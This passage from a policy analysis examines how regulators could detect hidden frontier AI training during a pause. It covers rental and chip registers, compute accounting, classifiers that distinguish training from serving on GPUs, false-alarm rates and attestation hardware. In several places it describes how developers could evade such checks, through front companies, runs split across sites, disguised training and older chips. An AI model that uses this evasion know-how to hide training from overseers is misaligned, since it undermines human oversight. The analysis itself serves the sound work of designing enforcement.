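SB 1047 set a lower threshold for further training of an existing model, but deciding what to count has since become harder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training then favours the better ones. Epoch AI reports that in one such project, INTELLECT-2, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A regulator that counted only the updates would record a fifth of the total. The two groups of machines can also be at different sites, and more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2.

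The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls as methods improve. If, for illustration, it halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, or about 4,000 H100s running for 90 days. A pause lasting several years would therefore need a schedule for lowering its compute threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary customers under the rule.

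### A register of large rentals

The most direct remedy is a central register in which providers record the number and type of chips, the site, the dates and the final user for every rental above a set size, even when that user rents through a reseller. To avoid double counting, the register would need to identify the block of machines and list Corran, Tessel and Larkmere under the same entry.

A database of large GPU rentals would be fairly small. Epoch AI estimated that the world had computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. If customers had rented all of it in blocks of 760, there would have been about 21,000 entries. If the stock has tripled again since then, there would be about 62,000. The real number would be lower, because many owners use their own chips and large customers rent far more than 760 at a time. A few dozen staff could look into the unusual entries.

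They would still have to decide which entries to add together. They could group customers that have the same owners, the same source of money or the same people administering their accounts. A match should lead to questions, not an automatic shutdown, because unrelated companies can share an investor, as the ten start-ups do. Evidence that the clusters were exchanging data would help to distinguish a divided training run from separate projects. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers might detect a divided run from how much data a cluster sends and which addresses it communicates with. The paper adds that this would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information, and that customers could probably disguise the pattern.

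The register could help stop a run in progress if providers filed when the rental began, but if they filed quarterly, a 90-day run might be over before anyone saw the entry. Even with late filings, the register would be valuable after a tip, because investigators could spend an afternoon finding every large rental by a suspected front company instead of writing to hundreds of providers.

### A register of chips

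A rental register does not include chips that a company buys for itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, secret sites may be hard to find, and distributed training can split one training run across many sites.

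Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A more technical option is for the chip, or a small processor beside it, to prove its rough location by how quickly it answers servers in known places. That would need better protection against tampering, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

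A chip register shows the regulator how much computing power exists at a site but not who is using it. Combined with rental records, it would let auditors check chip owners such as Corran the same way they check resellers. Building the register would take time because it would have to include millions of chips that owners already have.

### Reports by cluster size

Regulators could instead require reports only from sites above a certain capacity. Operators know their capacity and don't have to guess what customers will do with it. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so regulators might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. *The Closing Window* considers lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters and notes that this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Its other options include limiting the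 memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet companies to look for suspicious data transfers.

Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the connection between a group of chips and the outside world. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their external link is just wide enough for answers to users and too narrow for the updates that training needs. A paused developer could then keep serving customers from those chips. The idea is attractive because nobody has to read any code. However, Google later reduced the traffic that training needs by about a factor of 100, so the limit would have to be much tighter than it once seemed. The chips could also still train a small model among themselves.

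### Matching payments

To estimate hidden rentals from bank records, a regulator would need legal power to see the records and a way to convert dollars into computing power. That conversion is getting easier. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange company CME would list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices, giving computing power its first public reference price. At October's two H100 prices, a $207 million payment would buy 59 million to 76 million chip-hours.

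That estimate is accurate enough to reveal when a company has bought far more compute than it reported. It is less reliable if the payment also covers storage or staff, or if the company pays partly in shares or computing credits. Patterns also take longer to appear in payment records when companies pay monthly. Payment records are probably better for checking the register than for replacing it.

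### Accounting for the hours

Even a complete total of a developer's computing power doesn't show how much of it went into training. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre logs what its chips did, lets a verifier check the log, and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The verifier might check the log by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust.

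Suppose a paused developer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours, and says it used them only to serve its existing models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million chip-hours, so the verifier can rule one out by confirming what the chips did for a little over a third of the total. It must confirm 80 percent to rule out a run the size of Larkmere's, and more than 98 percent to rule out a run on 760 chips. A pause that bans small runs would therefore need far more thorough checks than one that bans only the largest.

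Baker and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. Verifiers have to establish that declared uses of computing power matched what the developer said, and that there were no undeclared uses in known data centres or hidden collections of chips. The paper outlines six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The last three need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

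Both studies mainly consider governments that cheat on international agreements. A company under a domestic pause would be a weaker opponent, since it can't stop the police from entering its offices or order a bank to destroy records. Plain registers and audits might work better against a company than against a state. They would also be available sooner, since most of the technical mechanisms need years of research, according to Scher and Thiergart.

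### Privacy and commercial secrets

A register of rentals would show when a company was preparing a large model, how much it was spending and which suppliers it depended on, even if the register held none of the customer's code, data or model weights. Competitors would like to know this, and resellers already guard their customer lists. With futures on GPU prices, traders could also profit from advance knowledge of a large rental. Officials with access would need trading restrictions similar to those on staff at a financial regulator.

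Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of chips over several months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The size limit protects universities and small companies but also leaves out many of the smaller runs that a paused developer could use. For those runs, a regulator could leave the detailed records with providers and require a court order to search them, so that a student who rents eight GPUs for a weekend does not end up in a government database.

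## Telling training from other work on rented GPUs

A register could show that Larkmere rented 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, but the same cluster could train a large model, serve a popular chatbot or simulate the climate. The provider would have to tell these uses apart by workload classification, without reading the customer's code or data. Classifiers have done this with about 98 percent accuracy in experiments on up to eight GPUs, but frontier training takes thousands of times as many chips. If hidden runs are rare, even a 2 percent error rate would make most alarms false.

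### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies for *Governing Through the Cloud* and found that providers often already collect the most useful signals. Billing records cover the number and type of chips and the length of the rental, and the provider also knows what network connects them. A customer who reserves tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run.

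Besides power use and the traffic between servers, providers meter the data that enters and leaves the cluster. Some record how busy each chip's processing cores are, how much memory it uses and how fast data moves in and out of that memory. Storage logs can also record how much data a job reads and writes.

Counters inside a chip can show which number formats it is using. AI developers mostly use short, less precise numbers, while most scientific programs need longer, more precise ones. Collecting this much detail about one customer would be unusual. Heim and colleagues write that a provider's terms of service would have to explain clearly how the provider collects and uses the data.

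The most direct evidence of training would be changes to a model's weights in memory, because the weights stay fixed when a model is only serving users. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers had no way to observe these changes.

### Why different kinds of work look different

Training repeats three steps. The model makes predictions about a batch of data (the forward pass), the chips calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and a program called an optimiser updates the weights. Serving a finished model needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

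In a large training run, thousands of chips usually calculate at the same time and then exchange results at the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how their power use falls by about 30 percent during each exchange, roughly once a second, and rises again when they resume calculating.

Serving a model has two main stages. Reading the user's prompt briefly keeps the processing cores busy. *TIDE* (2026), a study of wasted GPU time, reports that writing the answer depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to load the full model weights to produce each token, or fragment of text. Requests start and finish at different times, so their combined power use usually doesn't rise and fall in a regular cycle.

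| Work | Typical size and length | Activity on the chips | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (a new model from scratch) | Thousands of chips or more, for weeks or months | Steady and high, with regular dips | Heavy and regular between servers; little to the internet |
| Reinforcement learning | Varies; can now be very large | A mix of writing answers and updating the model | New weights go to the chips that write answers |
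| Fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) | Often a few chips, for hours or days | A cycle like pre-training, often slower with deeper dips | Like pre-training, on a smaller scale |
| Serving | One chip to many thousands, for as long as users want it | Changes with demand; often limited by memory speed | Requests come in and answers go out |
| Scientific computing | Varies widely | Often steady, with longer numbers | Depends on the program; can be heavy and regular |

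These are only tendencies, and some kinds of work look alike on almost every signal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Classifiers therefore usually combine several signals or several features of one signal.

To build a classifier that detects training, a provider runs known workloads on its own hardware and records the signals. It cuts the recordings into short windows and calculates features of each, such as average power and how regularly the pattern repeats. Many of the experiments use a random forest, a set of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a new window and votes on whether it shows training.

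The provider then chooses how many votes should trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more training but also mistakes more ordinary work for training. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would prefer a lower threshold than a cloud company would, since the company doesn't want to accuse its own customers.

### What the experiments tested

In an early public test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 jobs involving 26 kinds of neural network on a research cluster with 448 GPUs. They tried to identify the network from about 60 seconds of GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best method was right 93 percent of the time in the middle of a job but only 83 percent at the start, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every model. In a follow-up,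 *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), accuracy passed 95 percent.

All the labelled jobs were training, so these results show that a classifier can tell one model from another, not that it can tell training from serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nevertheless presents the 95 percent figure as accuracy in identifying AI training. Heim and colleagues described it correctly and cautioned that researchers had produced most such data by running standard programs on a few types of hardware, and that real customers' work would vary more.

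Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to tell training from other GPU work. They recorded nine readings a second during 1,404 runs of training, serving and other work such as rendering, simulation and cryptocurrency mining, on machines with up to eight GPUs. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate and misclassified 3.06 percent of non-training work as training. Its accuracy was above 99 percent on a GPU model missing from its training data, and averaged 97.6 percent on ordinary workloads that were also missing from that data.

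These readings come from the GPU's own counters, so the classifier works only if nobody has tampered with them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer version of the H100. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The optimiser's update was the easiest part of training to recognise.

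A later experiment suggests that unfamiliar serving is harder for a classifier to handle than unfamiliar models. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings. One version labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows but missed one run of hidden training entirely. Kimpson found nothing in either version from which an inspector could have predicted which result it would give. Kimpson's own monitor instead compares a GPU's current with recordings of declared work and flags anything that doesn't match.

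Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a way to detect training from the power use of a whole data centre, using a simulation. Their detector follows the regular power pattern of training, even when it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and needed only a meter that takes two readings a second. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but designed the model of serving themselves and had not checked it against real power data.

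| Experiment | Equipment | What it told apart | Main result | Unfamiliar work? | Disguised training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 448-GPU research cluster, with small separate jobs | 26 kinds of network, all in training | 93% accuracy | No | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | One to eight GPUs, nine models | Training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Training, serving and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | Yes, new models | Yes |
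| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Training from serving | At least 96% detected | No | Yes |
| Kimpson | One H200 | Declared from undeclared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Yes | Yes |

Classifiers could work better or worse at frontier scale. Training's repeating pattern in power use should be clearer in a large cluster, because it comes mostly from thousands of chips pausing to exchange results. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that the pattern changed power use by only about 0.4 percent. But large clusters also run several jobs at once and use software that the labs have heavily customised, which could make training harder to identify. A provider would need to test its classifier on its own clusters before relying on it.

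### How classification fails

The first problem is that on bare metal, the provider may have no trustworthy readings of how busy the chips are or how they use memory. Frontier labs often prefer bare metal, so providers may know least about the customers who matter most in a pause. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements that don't require trusting the server or the GPU, but these mainly show that a chip is in use, not what it is running.

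Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data even while a chip is processing it. This protects the customer from hackers and dishonest staff at the provider, but also makes it harder for the provider to check what the customer is running. The provider can still measure electricity use and network traffic volume from outside.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because generating answers to be scored is the same kind of computation as answering users. Generating these answers took 49 to 58 percent of the time in test runs for *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), while *BatchGen* (2026) puts the share at 60 to 80 percent.

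*RolloutPipe* (2026) reports that many training systems use separate groups of GPUs for writing answers and updating the model. A provider that hosted only the GPUs writing answers could correctly classify the work as running a model and still miss that it was part of a training run. It would have to examine network traffic as well as chip activity to notice that the GPUs kept receiving new weights and sent their answers to other servers instead of to users.

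Some ordinary work also looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, bulk processing that no user is waiting for, and non-AI programs that repeat a similar cycle. Even the A100's power management produced a regular signal. Inspectors could list such patterns for each site, but they would need access to the hardware to do so.

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from other work wouldn't show whose model a customer was training. A start-up and a paused developer can use the same chips and software, and their runs would then look the same from outside.

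Classifiers also become outdated, sometimes because engineers fix the inefficiencies that made a workload recognisable. *TIDE* found that idle and inefficient GPU time accounted for 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step of reinforcement learning, partly because some GPUs had to wait for others to finish long answers. A classifier could learn to recognise those gaps. But RolloutPipe lets training begin while the model is still writing other answers, and *CTRL* (2026) describes a system in which every GPU trains the model and generates answers at the same time. Developers would adopt these methods to save money, and a classifier trained on the older pattern might stop working.

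The data-centre detector has a similar weakness, because it looks for chips that train in step. Kimpson and colleagues did not test it on the newer methods that let groups of chips train semi-independently. During a pause of several years, a regulator would have to keep collecting examples of current methods and retesting classifiers.

Users can also disguise training, which lowered the detection rate to between 43 and 87 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests. However, disguise usually makes training slower or less effective.

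### Four hidden runs among 2,000 rentals

Suppose a regulator uses a classifier to monitor 2,000 large rentals, four of which contain hidden training runs. The classifier detects 90 percent of hidden runs and falsely flags 2 percent of the other rentals.

True alerts: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

False alarms: 1,996 × 0.02 ≈ 40

The regulator would receive about 44 alerts, of which about four would be true. This would narrow the search from 2,000 customers to 44, but cutting off everyone on the list would harm about ten innocent customers for each guilty one. If the classifier's errors were independent, there would also be about a one-in-three chance that it would miss at least one of the four runs.

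This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the classifier can tell hidden training from lawful training. Suppose 500 of the innocent customers are openly training models. A classifier that detects 90 percent of all training would flag about 450 of them. It would also flag about 30 of the other innocent customers and the same three or four hidden runs, so fewer than one alert in 100 would identify a hidden run.

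Error rates from the experiments don't translate directly into errors per rental. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their results from 30-second windows, and a 90-day rental contains about 259,000 of these. At a 3.06 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent customer would set off nearly 8,000 flags.

A provider would look for a pattern that lasts hours or days. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from each day's five-minute windows and had only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. Combining windows helps most when errors are random. If a classifier consistently mislabels an unusual program, watching for longer only increases its confidence in the wrong label.

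#### What each alert would need

Each of the 44 alerts would need an explanation before anyone shut down a cluster. The provider would first rule out a faulty sensor and check whether the customer had recently changed its workload. It could then ask the customer's engineers what they were running and compare their answer with job logs. These checks would probably explain many of the alerts, for example when a company had started summarising millions of documents overnight.

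If the answer didn't fit the signals, an investigator would check the customer's payments, login records and staff for signs of a hidden client. The investigator might need to see the code, inspect saved copies of the model or rerun part of the work, but only in the few cases that remained unexplained. Those steps expose trade secrets, so a law could require a court order for them.

Investigators must work quickly to stop a run in progress. If each alert took one investigator two weeks, the 44 alerts would take 88 weeks of work. Four investigators would need 22 weeks, by which time a 90-day run would have ended. A staff of 22 could finish in four weeks, but while a government could afford that many investigators, a small GPU cloud could not.

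### Checking what customers declare

Customers could reduce the number of alerts by declaring in advance what they planned to run. Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect these declarations from large customers, check them with a classifier, and investigate when its result differs from the declaration or is uncertain. The 500 companies openly training models would then no longer cause alerts just for training they had declared.

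Kimpson's monitor takes this approach further and needs no examples of training. Kimpson recorded the current of one GPU while it served a small model and while it was idle, then set the monitor to flag anything that looked different. In a day of tests, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the same frequency on each of 10,000 GPUs would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large cluster would need a way to combine readings from many chips.

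An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The monitor also flagged harmless non-AI programs almost continuously, so customers would have to declare everything they ran. This is easier for a company serving one model than for a research group that tries something new each day.

When Kimpson made a short reference recording on one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of serving on other days. A bad reference can also make the monitor miss training and raise no alarms at all. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

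Larkmere could pass such a check by declaring that it was training its own model, since the signals would match. It would therefore also have to declare who the work was for, as in Egan and Heim's scheme.

Providers could start collecting declarations immediately, and Heim and colleagues considered it likely that providers could recognise large pre-training and serving workloads. Kimpson's stricter monitor is less ready, since it has worked only on a single GPU with a small model. Declarations also reveal business plans. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so a customer renting their GPUs might have to tell a competitor when it was about to train a new model. Filing the declaration with a regulator would avoid this, but the regulator would then need access to the provider's signals.

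Detailed power recordings create privacy risks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 readings, so a regulator could collect much coarser recordings, which would probably reveal less if they leaked.

### Sampled audits

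Auditors could also closely examine a random sample of rentals, including those a classifier had not flagged. This would help with bare-metal rentals, where the provider lacks some of the signals, and with methods too new for the classifier to recognise.

Random audits must cover many rentals to find rare violations. If auditors examined 200 of the 2,000 rentals and always recognised a hidden run, they would have about a 34 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 90 percent chance, they would need to examine about 875. Random audits are therefore better for deterring developers and measuring how much a classifier misses, while alerts are more efficient for choosing which customers to investigate.

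An auditor could read job logs and interview engineers without new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year. Rerunning a sample of the declared work would give stronger evidence, but the auditor would need the customer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a mutually trusted data centre, which they thought could take one to six years to develop. A domestic regulator might be able to start reruns sooner, since it could rely on courts and confidentiality laws.

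Rerunning work also helps an auditor judge whether anything is missing from the declaration. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation could fit within a measured amount of power. Kimpson reports that the estimate becomes much more precise once an inspector can rerun the declared work. Some gaps between declared and actual computation would still be innocent. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵.

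Auditors would also need proof that a customer hadn't replaced its records after being chosen for an audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that monitor all data entering and leaving a data centre and store a time-stamped fingerprint of it. An auditor could later check the customer's records against the fingerprints, which don't reveal the data. The design is still schematic.

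### Hardware that attests what it ran

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about which program it ran without revealing the customer's data. This technology, which underlies confidential computing, could eventually let a customer prove to a provider or regulator what kind of work it had done.

Nvidia's H100 offered a version of this for single chips in 2024. Scher and Thiergart estimated that using it for secure tests of AI models would take one to four years, and were unsure whether existing chips could resist a well-resourced attacker. They also described adding a tamper-proof processor to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

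Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need similar protection wherever the user controls the machine. The GPU would have to supply readings that the user couldn't alter, sign them so nobody could substitute old ones, and confirm that the monitoring software was genuine. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari described this as work that hardware engineers still had to do.

Attestation could reveal less about customers than an audit does, because a regulator might receive only a signed answer to a narrow question, such as whether a program had updated a model's weights. But customers would have to trust the chipmaker and whoever decided which programs were permitted. They would also have reason to worry that a regulator could later use the same hardware to restrict other kinds of computing.

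The usefulness of attestation in a pause would depend on how many chips had it. If a rule required it only on new chips, a front company could rent older ones, and providers would still have to rely on declarations, classifiers and audits for those chips.
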